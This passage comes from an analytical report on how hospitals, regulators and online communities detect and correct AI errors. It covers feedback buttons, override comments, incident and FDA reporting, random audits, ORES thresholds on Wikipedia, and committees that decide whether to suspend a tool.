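The 5.8% is the share of answers that somebody rated, not the share of errors that somebody reported. The researchers did not assess the other 768 answers, so the number of errors is unknown. Assuming all 22 negative ratings identified real errors, the physicians reported about half of the errors if 5% of the answers were wrong, and about one in seven if 20% were.

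The comments were more informative than the ratings. One physician wrote that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology reports, and the team traced this to pathology results that the software had not indexed correctly. That fault could have affected many other patients, and a thumbs-down alone would not have revealed it. Counting only the negative ratings would also have missed two thumbs-up ratings whose comments described mistakes, including a garbled account of an eye operation.

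The hospital then released the assistant to its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people sent it about 20,000 messages but rated less than 1% of its answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen, and became keener because they knew researchers were watching. Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers in the pilot to about 0.5%. A manager who tracked complaints per answer might have concluded that the assistant had improved, even if people were only rating it less often.

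In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Several distrusted feedback buttons because clicks are selective. One objected that "some will click, some won't click and you often click the errors". Clicks made mostly on errors can't show what share of the outputs were right. When only some radiologists click, the results also reflect their particular patients and habits. A similar problem arose with an AI scribe, which looked unusually bad at sleep medicine because of feedback from a single sleep specialist.

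Clicking also takes time, and hospitals buy AI partly to save radiologists' time. One of the 16 said of work on an AI project, "I had to do it voluntarily without getting paid". Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for feedback, for example with a discount or paid research time, because the feedback is valuable to a private company.

Fewer people will use a feedback button if they have to give more detail. Radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong called feedback a "must-have", particularly for mistakes that a system keeps repeating, such as flagging a nipple shadow or a heart-monitor lead as disease. The AI developers in the same study said that right-or-wrong clicks gave them too little information to help much. They wanted experienced doctors to explain what kind of error it was, where on the image and why. But they also wanted feedback to be effortless, and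 one warned that "even one extra click is not okay" in a task that doctors repeat a hundred times.

The radiologists in that study read about 31 chest X-rays a day. If detailed feedback took 20 seconds, giving it on every image would take about ten minutes a day. The software could instead prompt them for it on one randomly chosen image a day, which would take 20 seconds and would also collect feedback on cases that nobody would have complained about.

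### Comments left when overriding

Many hospital alerts let doctors type a reason for dismissing them. Hospitals keep these comments for audits, but the people who maintain the alerts usually don't see them. A student researcher reading the comments at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that included Brigham and Women's, noticed how angry some were. Doctors had responded to an alert recommending a heart drug with "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid".

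*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether such comments could identify faulty alerts. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those drew ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments on each of the 120 rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. Sixty-two rules were broken, meaning that at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's logic. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in a patient's record. These 75 malfunctioning rules made up 26.6% of the 282.

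A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all alerts were wrong. The true share of broken rules may be higher, though, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors replied that the patient had been tested recently, and the reviewers found that the alert fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the team corrected the rule, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977. Another alert prompted doctors to order blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. It also fired for patients who used cyclosporine eye drops and didn't need the tests.

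A hospital with many rules may not have time to read every comment, so the study tested three ways to choose which rules to investigate first. One ranked rules by how often their alerts drew a comment. Another ranked them by the share of their comments that contained words or punctuation from a list suggesting annoyance. The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that learns which words are typical of each category. The researchers trained it on ten comments from each rule, after a person had marked which ones deserved investigation.

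| Ranking method | Malfunctioning rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12 or 13 | 0.50 |
| How often alerts drew a comment | 8 | 0.49 |
| Share of comments with cranky words | 16 | 0.72 |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 0.74 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule above a randomly chosen sound one. Counting comments did no better than chance, possibly because some sound alerts draw many comments from doctors explaining a reasonable exception, such as a patient who declined the drug. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work.

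Partners didn't need either method to choose what to read, because the comments averaged only 25 characters and the 36,369 in the study came to about 55 a day. The group began sending each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the cranky ones highlighted.

Comments that users write when they override an alert can reveal a rule that has been wrong since it was introduced. A chart of alert counts can't, because the error never changes the count. Users can't override an alert that doesn't appear, so comments won't reveal missing alerts like those that Wright and colleagues investigated.

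The method also depends on people writing meaningful comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users entered free text in fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so only about one override in a thousand came with a readable comment. Most users picked a reason from a menu or gave none, and the most common choice, "physician approved override", doesn't show whether the alert was right.

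Cranky comments may not work as well for language models. All the comments on an alert concern one fixed rule, so an engineer can count similar complaints together and read the rule to see whether they are justified. Each draft from an AI scribe is different, and there is no written rule to check it against. Somebody has to sort the complaints into types, such as mixed-up speakers or missing test results, before anyone can count them. A language model could probably do much of that sorting.

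Comments on draft notes are also harder to collect than comments on alerts. An alert interrupts the doctor, and the software can display a prompt for a reason when the doctor dismisses it. A doctor corrects a draft note by typing over it, and the software can record what changed but not why. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot edited about 85% of drafts, no doubt often for style rather than to fix errors.

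Anger is also a poor guide to confident errors, because doctors get annoyed when an alert is plainly wrong about a patient they know, but not when they read a false sentence as true. Having someone read every comment is the simplest part of the method and probably the part that carries over best. The remark about pathology reports in Brussels and one clinician's complaint about Canvas Medical's scribe each helped to uncover a fault that affected more than one answer.

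### Incident systems inside the organisation

An incident report gives a fuller account than a rating or a comment. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) describes two assumptions behind voluntary reporting in hospitals. One is that many near misses usually precede a serious event and share its causes, so a hospital can learn from them before anyone is hurt. The other is that witnesses know details of what led to an incident and would soon forget them if nobody asked.

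By that reasoning, a doctor who deletes an invented diagnosis of diabetes before signing a note has had a near miss, though the doctor may well regard it as ordinary editing. One of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed pointed out that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event" or set up a way to report one to the vendor. Doctors have an established process for both with medicines.

Requiring clinicians to report every error would produce too many reports. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot found invented content in 11.5% of the drafts they graded. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 AI-drafted notes a day would get 115 reports a day. If each took five minutes to write, clinicians would spend almost ten hours a day in total on them. Limiting reports to errors with potential for serious harm, which physicians found in 5.3% of drafts, would still produce 53 a day. It might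 be more practical to require one report for each new type of error, plus a report for every error that reached a patient.

Errors that got past the overseer are also the riskiest to report, because a doctor who discovers a mistake a week after signing has to report their own failure as well as the software's. *Beyond the report* (2026), a study of maternity services, warns against treating incident reports as neutral records, because they also reflect the design of the form, the culture of the workplace and what each person thinks they are risking. ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, ranked failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth among its top ten safety concerns for 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*.

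Some radiology departments have made reporting easier. Chow and colleagues' interviewees described a folder in the imaging system where radiologists could save cases the AI got wrong, and a QR code that opened a short form. The doctors who led the AI work had paid time to review every flagged case. They explained to colleagues what was causing the model's errors and passed the cases to the vendor.

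That explanation matters because people stop reporting when they never hear back. One radiologist had learned that colleagues report more when they find out what happened to earlier reports, and "otherwise it just fades off and they go back to their routine". This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the fall in ratings in Brussels. Ten of the 16 radiologists interviewed were not yet monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage, so the interviews are better evidence about obstacles than about what works. The interviewer also worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants.

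Problems reported to the hospital may not reach the vendor. One interviewee said the vendor had suggested no way to monitor its product and "did not set up a feedback mechanism". In other places, the vendor wanted the cases, but the hospital's data-protection rules delayed sharing them.

### ECRI and the aviation model

Someone who sees reports from ten hospitals may recognize a recurring fault that looks like a one-off at each of them. ECRI has collected reports of problems with medical devices from hospitals and clinicians since 1972. According to Pennic (2026), it expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to cover AI explicitly, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient.

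Reporting to ECRI is free and confidential. Its clinicians and engineers sort and investigate each report, then tell the sender what they found. Few of the other channels come with a promise of a reply. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators with advice on reducing it.

ECRI published a survey of 124 people when it announced the expansion. Most of them were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance at their organisations. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

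These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI outputs are wrong. The most revealing figure is probably the 35% who couldn't say whether they had encountered an AI error, because many of the respondents work in the jobs that incident reports are supposed to inform. ECRI says that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

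NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential channel for American aviation, since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe near misses and mistakes, including their own, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

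ECRI keeps reports confidential but can't protect doctors from punishment, because it has no power over the hospitals and licensing boards that discipline them. Protection from punishment matters most for AI errors that a professional has already accepted. A doctor who signed a patient record containing a false statement has good reason to stay quiet unless those who could punish the doctor have promised leniency for prompt reports.

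### What reports to the FDA leave out

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Individual clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. A malfunction must be reported only if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

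Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Most were about a machine that identifies microbes in laboratory samples or an app-based home blood glucose monitor. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reports for only 36 of the 691 devices (5.2%) on a different list.

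The other 655 devices may be very safe, or few people may use them, or users may not have recognised or reported the devices' errors. Readers of the database can't tell these possibilities apart because it doesn't record how often people use each device. For the same reason, the glucose monitor's many reports don't show that it is dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have been diligent about reporting.

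Many reports also lack basic information. None of the 943 recorded where the event happened. 32% had no date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with about 43%. The missing location is a serious gap for AI because a model can perform well at one hospital and badly at another with different patients.

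The categories can also mislead. The database listed two deaths, but according to the reports, the device was not responsible for either. In another case, HeartFlow's heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

Reports usually can't show whether a device caused an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes lawsuits in which two patients who had strokes allege that the AI in TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons, contributed to their injuries. The company that now owns TruDi said the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". Reuters could not verify the allegations and notes that the FDA doesn't intend the reports to determine causes.

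Some AI faults can't be seen in a report about a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no individual report could show it, because one in five patients given an 80% chance by a well-calibrated device wouldn't have the disease either. Also, no one would have to report a tool that doctors find useless and ignore.

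Researchers who want to study these reports have trouble finding them. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues doubted that it had classified every device correctly. Elsewhere, they had to search for products they already knew and then look for similar ones.

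The FDA has been moving its safety reports into a single system. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* (2026) reported in March that the new system would replace seven databases, and that MAUDE was due to be replaced in May. A single database will be easier to search, but it will have the same gaps unless people fill in more of the form and somebody records how often each device is used.

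### Estimating the errors that nobody reports

Suppose an AI scribe produces 10,000 notes that contain 200 errors. Half of the errors are obvious, such as a drug name turned into nonsense, and half are subtle, such as a plausible but wrong dose. Clinicians report 20% of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones. In general, the number of reports $n$ is the number of errors $N$ multiplied by the share that people report, $r$:

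$$n_{\text{obvious}}=100\times0.20=20,\qquad n_{\text{subtle}}=100\times0.02=2.$$

The log contains ten times as many reports of obvious errors as of less obvious ones, although the two kinds are equally common. A vendor that chose what to fix by counting reports would work on the obvious errors, which clinicians are better at catching themselves.

The log is also a misleading measure of progress. If the vendor eliminated half of the obvious errors, reports would fall by 45%, from 22 to 12, while errors would fall by 25%. If the hospital then ran a campaign that doubled both reporting rates, reports would rise to 24, more than at the start, with no increase in errors.

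Nobody can correct these figures from the log alone, because it contains $n$ but not $r$. A random audit can estimate $N$ directly. Suppose the hospital draws 500 of the 10,000 notes at random, and experts compare each with a recording of the visit. On average, they would find five obvious errors and five subtle ones. With those counts, the 95% interval for each kind would run from about 33 to 232 errors in all 10,000 notes, so the totals would remain very uncertain. But the audit would be strong evidence against the log's ten-to-one ratio of obvious to subtle errors. If that ratio were correct, an audit that found ten errors would include five or more subtle ones only about one time in a thousand.

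With both the audit and the log, the hospital could also estimate the reporting rates. It could then use those rates to estimate the total number of errors from later reports without another audit, but only if people kept reporting at the same rates. In Brussels, the share of answers that people rated fell to about a sixth of its earlier level within months.

Auditors miss subtle errors too, especially if they read only the note. Comparing the note with the recording helps, and planting known errors in the sample shows how many the auditors catch. Griot and colleagues recommend sampling conversations at random and using software to look for unsafe or inconsistent answers.

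Automatic comparisons can cover every case, and different comparisons find different faults.

| What people rarely report | What would find it |
|---|---|
| Plausible false statements and omissions in notes | Experts compare a random sample of notes with recordings |
| Alerts that stop appearing | Software counts each rule's alerts daily and flags sudden changes |
| Alerts that have never worked | Staff run test cases that should trigger each rule |
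| Badly calibrated scores | Software compares scores with outcomes for many patients |
| Disagreements that radiologists don't mention | Software compares the AI's findings with radiologists' signed reports |

Radiology is well suited to such comparisons because radiologists already write a report on every scan. Among the people Chow and colleagues interviewed, most who had made the comparison did it by hand, which is slow. One used language-processing software to extract the diagnosis from each report and list the scans where it differed from the AI's. The radiologists don't have to click anything, so the list doesn't depend on which of them choose to report disagreements.

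Such software can misread an ambiguous report, and some of the other interviewees were wary of using one imperfect program to check another. A person therefore has to review the disagreements it finds. Like the lists in ORES-Inspect, the comparison misses errors that the human and the model share. To estimate how many there are, the hospital would need a second radiologist to read a random sample of the scans on which the first radiologist and the AI agreed, without seeing either answer.

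## Arrangements that let experts change the system they use

An audit can show a hospital that its AI scribe records made-up diagnoses, but the errors will continue until somebody changes the software or how the hospital uses it. Any change that stops an error from recurring is a correction. Some corrections require only the authority to stop using a system, while others require its training data, its code and a powerful computer. The table lists seven ways to make corrections, roughly in order of the access they need.

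| Lever | What changes | What a person needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | Nobody sees or acts on its output | Authority over its use |
| Narrow its use | It handles fewer kinds of case, or has less power to act | Authority, and some idea of where it fails |
| Move a threshold | It flags more cases or fewer | Control of the cut-off, and figures on errors at each setting |
| Edit a rule | A condition that a person wrote | Permission to edit, and the skill to read the rule |
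| Fix the inputs | The information that reaches the model | Access to the data feeds or the code that prepares them |
| Relabel data | The examples that define a right answer | Access to the training or test examples |
| Retrain | The model itself | All the data, the code, computing power and permission to release the result |

The order is only approximate. For example, a doctor can correct a wrong entry in a patient's record without special access, while removing a misleading input from a model usually requires retraining it.

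Switching off a system stops its errors but also gives up its benefits. Halfaker and Geiger estimate that checking all 290,000 daily edits to Wikipedia's language editions would take 483 hours a day at ten edits a minute. A reasonably good model can set aside 90% of those edits, leaving about 48 hours of work, with almost all of the most blatant vandalism among the edits left to check. Without the model, volunteers would have to spend another 435 hours a day or let more vandalism through.

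### Moving a threshold

ORES, the scoring service behind the coloured dots on Wikipedia's list of recent changes, published test results for its models. One model for English Wikipedia was tested on 19,445 edits, of which 743 were damaging. The table shows the model's errors at different cut-offs. The figures for the 0.32 cut-off are approximate because they were calculated by applying published error rates to the test counts.

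| Setting | Damaging edits caught | False negatives (damage missed) | False positives (good edits flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0 | 743 | 0 |
| Model's default prediction | 412 | 331 | 713 |
| Cut-off of 0.32 | 557 | 186 | 1,627 |
| Flag everything | 743 | 0 | 18,702 |

Moving the threshold from the default to 0.32 catches about 145 more damaging edits but also flags about 914 more good ones, or roughly six for each extra damaging edit. This may be worthwhile if volunteers review the flagged edits, since checking a good one takes only a few seconds. It is harder to justify if a bot reverts flagged edits automatically, because the good contributions would be lost.

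ORES therefore let the developers of each tool choose a cut-off. A bot's developer could ask for the cut-off that caught the most damage while keeping at least 90% of its flags correct. The developer of a tool for human patrollers could ask for the cut-off that left the fewest edits to review while catching 75% of the damage.

A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built PatruBOT, a bot that reverted any edit with an ORES score above a set threshold. The threshold was far too low, and confused editors began asking the ORES team why ORES was rejecting their edits. The team didn't understand the complaints until somebody told them about the bot. Spanish Wikipedia's editors then checked its reverts together on a public page and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked its account. SeroBOT replaced it in 2018 with a higher threshold.

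Nobody needed to change the model or ask permission from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers. Blocking PatruBOT ended its wrongful reverts, and a higher cut-off should produce fewer wrongful reverts, but Halfaker and Geiger give no error counts for either bot. Letting different people control the model and the tools that use it also had a drawback, because the people whose edits disappeared complained to the wrong team.

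A new cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, somebody has to give the model better information or examples, or build a better model.

### How ORES divided the work

In most organisations, the same engineers decide what a model should predict, collect the training examples, build the model and design the screens that display its output. Wikipedia worked in much the same way before ORES. In Wikipedia's first 15 years, only three projects managed to score edits to a whole language edition as they arrived, and their developers mostly designed the tools that used the scores too.

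ORES separated these jobs so that editors without programming skills could do some of them:

1. An editor asked for a model and explained what it should predict.
2. Volunteers labelled examples, or helped engineers to extract judgements that editors had already recorded on the site.
3. Engineers and volunteers chose the *features*, the measurable properties of an edit or article that the model would use, and the engineers trained it.
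4. Anyone could request the model's scores and test them.
5. Tool developers chose cut-offs and decided what to do with the scores, and each Wikipedia community regulated the tools.

By 2020, the service had 110 models covering 44 languages. Its engineers still had to approve every new model, and the team never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers.

Labelling let editors influence what the model counted as an error. When the team discussed "damage" with patrollers, it learned that they wanted to treat a vandal and a well-meaning beginner differently, even if both had made an article worse. The labelling form therefore had separate questions about damage and good faith, and the team built a model for each. The form also hid who had made the edit, so that labellers would not mark down newcomers for being new.

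Italian editors helped to fix one of the model's inputs, its list of suspicious words. Their local coordinator, Rotpunkt, set up a page for reporting false positives, and within hours volunteers were sorting the reports by type. One group involved corrections to the verb "to have". The model treated "ha" as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in English, but in Italian it means "has". The engineers removed "ha" from the Italian list and kept "hahaha". They report "clear improvements" but give no figures. A single complaint about the verb might have looked like an ordinary mistake, but several together showed that the word list was at fault.

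After using a model of article quality for a year, Basque editors thought it gave too much weight to category links, which group articles by subject. The team removed that feature and retrained the model. Its test scores fell slightly, but editors said its ratings matched their idea of quality better. The editors may well have been right, because test scores only measure agreement with the labels, and a year of use can reveal things that labellers missed. But they had asked for the change, which may have inclined them to favour the new version, and Halfaker and Geiger don't describe a comparison in which editors rated the two versions without knowing which was which.

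### Testing a complaint about bias

Soon after the launch, editors reported that ORES was unfair to people who edited without an account. The engineers could test this because ORES allowed *feature injection*, which means asking for a score with one of the inputs changed. They scored each edit in a test set three times, keeping everything but the author details the same: with the real author details, as if the author were unregistered, and as if the author were newly registered.

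The engineers compared the model then in use, a linear support vector machine, with gradient boosting. A linear support vector machine classifies edits as damaging or harmless using a weighted sum of their features, while gradient boosting combines many small decision trees. When the engineers marked every author as unregistered or new, the support vector machine labelled nearly all the edits as damaging, but gradient boosting could still distinguish good edits from bad ones. The team was already considering switching to gradient boosting, and the results gave it a strong reason to do so.

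Under the new approach, the model's scores still depended on who the author was. In one published example, the model gave an edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if its author was registered and 8.8% if not. That may be reasonable if unregistered people do more damage, but two people can still get different scores for the same edit.

This is better evidence than most accounts of user feedback provide, because it compares both models on the same edits. It shows that the old model depended far too heavily on the author's status, but not how many fewer good newcomer edits patrollers reverted after the switch. Levonian and colleagues later built ORES-Inspect for that kind of audit.

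### Jade and the problem of recording disagreement

Patrollers who used ORES were constantly making decisions that showed whether its scores were right. But retraining the model on those decisions would reinforce some of its errors, according to an exchange on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models*. A flag makes patrollers more likely to revert an edit, so a model trained on those reverts would be trained to repeat some of its own false positives. The team still wanted to store false positives, because they could reveal trends and help it decide what to fix first.

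Jade, short for Judgment and Dialog Engine, was supposed to give editors a place to record such disagreements. The first proposal, Wikimedia Phabricator's *JADE*, would have let people see how ORES had classified their work and refute it in their own words. Anyone who then asked ORES for a score would have received the refutation too. Programmers could have set a bot to leave an edit alone if a person had already judged it harmless. Editors could also have reviewed refutations and hidden abusive ones.

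By May 2018, a prototype of Jade was running on test servers (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Status Update (May 2, 2018)*). Other developers worried that Jade might create an enormous number of new pages, or that people would use it to get abusive text past Wikipedia's filters. In 2020, the team reduced the plan to a trial on a few small wikis (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy pilot of Jade to a small set of wikis*). The trial never happened. Somebody closed the ticket as complete, but another developer pointed out that Jade wasn't switched on anywhere. In April 2021, the ticket's status changed to "declined". The Foundation had stopped working on Jade, and developers archived the code that July (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Archive Jade extension*). There is therefore no evidence about whether Jade would have reduced errors.

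*Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets Wikipedia editors choose edits, label them and discuss the labels in public. The tool records where editors disagree instead of requiring a single correct label for each edit. Editors who tried it on English Wikipedia also refined the label definitions and decided which edits belonged in the collection.

The resulting data is for testing models, which avoids some of the circularity, especially if editors label an edit before they see a score. A community could use the data to show that a proposed model does badly on edits that matter to it, but someone who controls the servers still has to act on the result. The field study shows that editors can build a test together, but it doesn't measure whether any model in use then made fewer errors.

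### What editors lost when ORES was replaced

In 2023, the Wikimedia Foundation asked ORES users to move within five months to Lift Wing, a newer system for hosting models. The old models moved too, but the Foundation chose to focus on newer "revert risk" models, which predict whether somebody will undo an edit. Chris, a member of its machine-learning team, explained the reasons on a public mailing list that September. Years of building separate models had covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis. A single model that worked in any language could serve all of them, and a small team could maintain it.

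Aaron Halfaker, who had led the work on ORES before he left the Foundation, objected in the same discussion. He argued that a revert is a poor sign of damage, since people also undo good edits, and that the new model no longer distinguished vandals from well-meaning beginners. He said his early results showed that it was significantly worse than the old models for patrolling English Wikipedia. The engineer Luca Toscano replied that most of the old models had never been retrained on recent data, and that developers who had switched were happy. A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator doubted that the new model would suit Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, whose models had always been different.

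Both sides had a reasonable case. A model designed with Italian editors is of little use to editors in languages that never get their own, and an old model gradually becomes less suited to new kinds of vandalism. Halfaker knew the subject well, but he was also defending his own project with unpublished results. The developers' satisfaction is also weak evidence, because they may like a service for being easy to use without having counted its errors.

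The temporary replacement for the old ORES interface also lacked feature injection and the tool for choosing thresholds. Toscano said that the logs showed nobody using them, and offered to restore a function if somebody had a valid use for it. Usage logs are a sensible way to decide which everyday features to maintain, but they work less well for tools that people use to investigate faults. Editors might need feature injection only once in several years, as they did when they suspected bias against unregistered contributors. Outsiders may also struggle to find out what they can still change. According to a later ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public pages still described ORES as hosting about 110 models.

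### The article summaries that editors stopped

In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation paused a trial of AI-written article summaries before it launched, after Wikipedia's editors objected. The two-week trial would have offered the summaries to about a tenth of readers on the mobile site. 404 Media reported that editors raised a long series of objections. They feared that unreliable summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation, and pointed out that articles already begin with a summary that volunteers have written and can correct.

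The editors had no access to the model and no formal power over the Foundation's software, but the Foundation could hardly ignore them because Wikipedia depends on their unpaid work. Hospital employees who object to a new AI scribe probably have less influence. Pausing the trial protected readers from any errors in the summaries, but it also stopped anyone from finding out how many errors there would have been or whether readers found the summaries useful.

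Dutch editors had earlier reached a compromise over a model to rate articles. Many opposed it at first, partly because they didn't think an algorithm could measure what they valued. They became much more open to it when they learned that it would use their own quality scale and that only people who chose to install an add-on would see its ratings, and they approved a trial. Restricting a model to willing users limits who its mistakes affect while people learn how it behaves, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

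### Rules that moderators can edit

Reddit's volunteer moderators can change part of the moderation system themselves. They write the rules that a program called AutoModerator applies to posts and comments in their community. A simple rule might remove any comment that contains a certain insult and comes from an account less than two days old. If the rule removes a comment that quotes the insult to complain about it, a moderator can find the rule, see why it applied and add an exception, which takes effect straight away.

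A moderator who works with a learned classifier has no such line to edit. The model may have given the comment a high score because of the insult, the words around it or a combination of many small signals. The moderator can restore the comment, and may be able to raise the cut-off, but that would also let through abusive comments with similar scores. To get the model to distinguish quoting an insult from using one, somebody would have to collect examples and retrain it.

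Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, interviewed Reddit moderators about AutoModerator, which applies rules that moderators write. The program saved them a lot of work, but its rules often couldn't take context into account, so moderators still had to look for comments it had removed by mistake. Writing precise rules also takes some technical skill, and the moderators who have it write most of them. Other moderators may understand the community just as well but depend on these colleagues to change the rules. The study describes how moderators correct AutoModerator but doesn't compare its error rates before and after those corrections.

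Hospital alerts provide better evidence. After users' comments exposed the faulty rules about potassium tests and beta blockers, corrections cut the potassium alerts by about half and nearly eliminated the beta blocker alerts. Most of the eliminated alerts were presumably unwarranted, since they came from a known fault, but a count of alerts can't show whether any useful ones were lost too.

Editing a rule can also introduce an error, as happened when somebody in Boston accidentally disabled the lead-test reminder. A hospital that lets more people edit rules also needs a reliable record of changes and a set of test patients for whom each alert should appear.

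### Approving updates in Brussels

A hospital may be able to control which version of a language model its staff use, even though it can't edit a rule to stop the model from leaving out test results. At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, physicians known as champions approve or reject updates to the model behind the hospital's assistant, a decision that a vendor would usually make.

The hospital can offer them this choice because it runs the assistant on its own server, using a model whose weights anyone can download. Griot and colleagues put the server's cost at $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for other projects. They estimate that the equipment for a smaller model that does this kind of work would cost less than $50,000. When a hospital rents a model from a vendor, the vendor may replace it without asking.

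The hospital's own team also controls what the model reads. For each question, the software supplies up to 20 internal documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters. From other hospitals and clinics, it takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports, on the assumption that discharge letters contain everything important. If doctors found that the assistant kept missing an operation from years ago, the team could change those limits without changing the model.

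The approval step depends on how well the champions test each update. If an update introduced a serious mistake into 2% of answers, a champion who tried 50 questions would have a 36% chance of seeing no such mistakes ($0.98^{50}$). The champions would do better with a fixed collection of difficult cases, including past errors that users had reported, although few users send such reports. Griot's team studied whether staff would adopt the assistant and deliberately did not measure clinical outcomes, so its account does not show that the arrangement reduces errors.

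### Nurses as go-betweens at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a model called Sepsis Watch in November 2018. It estimates which emergency patients have or will soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts go to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team rather than directly to doctors. A nurse looks at the patient's record and phones the emergency doctor, who decides what to do.

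Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this work in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) and found that making the system useful took a good deal of skill that nobody had planned for. Nurses learned when to call a busy doctor and how to present a warning they couldn't fully explain, since the model's output doesn't include reasons. They also had to deal with doctors who didn't welcome a nurse's call about their patients.

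This arrangement limits the model's use by having a nurse check its warnings before they interrupt a doctor. Because a few nurses see hundreds of alerts, they are also more likely than any single doctor to notice that the model keeps making the same mistake. But the nurses can't change the model, and they can pass on what they notice only if somebody on the technical team listens. Elish and Watkins relied on interviews and observation, so their study is good evidence of how much the system depended on the nurses, but it doesn't show how many errors the nurses prevented.

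### Committees and conditions for suspending a tool

Many hospitals leave decisions about correction to a committee. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews frameworks for governing AI in healthcare. Recommendations found in more than one framework included a committee with clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and patients, a place for staff to report errors, and a way to abandon a tool after major errors. Duke's health system uses such a framework, with several checkpoints at which reviewers can stop a model. The framework covered 52 models when its designers published their account. This shows that a large hospital system can run such a process, but not how many faulty models it stopped.

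Smaller hospitals may not have the staff for such arrangements. Hussein and colleagues found that most frameworks suited large academic centres with plenty of specialists. They also cite research showing that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias. A committee that doesn't know how often a tool is wrong has little basis for suspending it.

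In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Haimovich and Fazel (2026) recommend that hospitals decide before adopting a tool what results would make them withdraw it. Deciding early matters because people have more reason to explain away bad results once the hospital has paid for the tool and staff depend on it. The recommendation comes from a literature review and rests more on good sense than on evidence that such conditions reduce errors.

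The conditions need careful design too. Suppose a hospital is willing to accept serious errors in 3% of its AI-drafted notes. It checks 200 random notes a month and suspends the AI scribe if 12 or more contain a serious error. If the true rate stays at 3%, the scribe has about a 2% chance of failing each month and a 20% chance of being suspended needlessly at least once in a year. If the rate doubles to 6%, the scribe has a 54% chance of failing in any month and a 90% chance of failing within three months. A lower limit would catch the deterioration sooner but cause more needless suspensions. The committee faces the same trade-off as Wikipedia's patrollers, but its decision affects a whole system rather than one edit.

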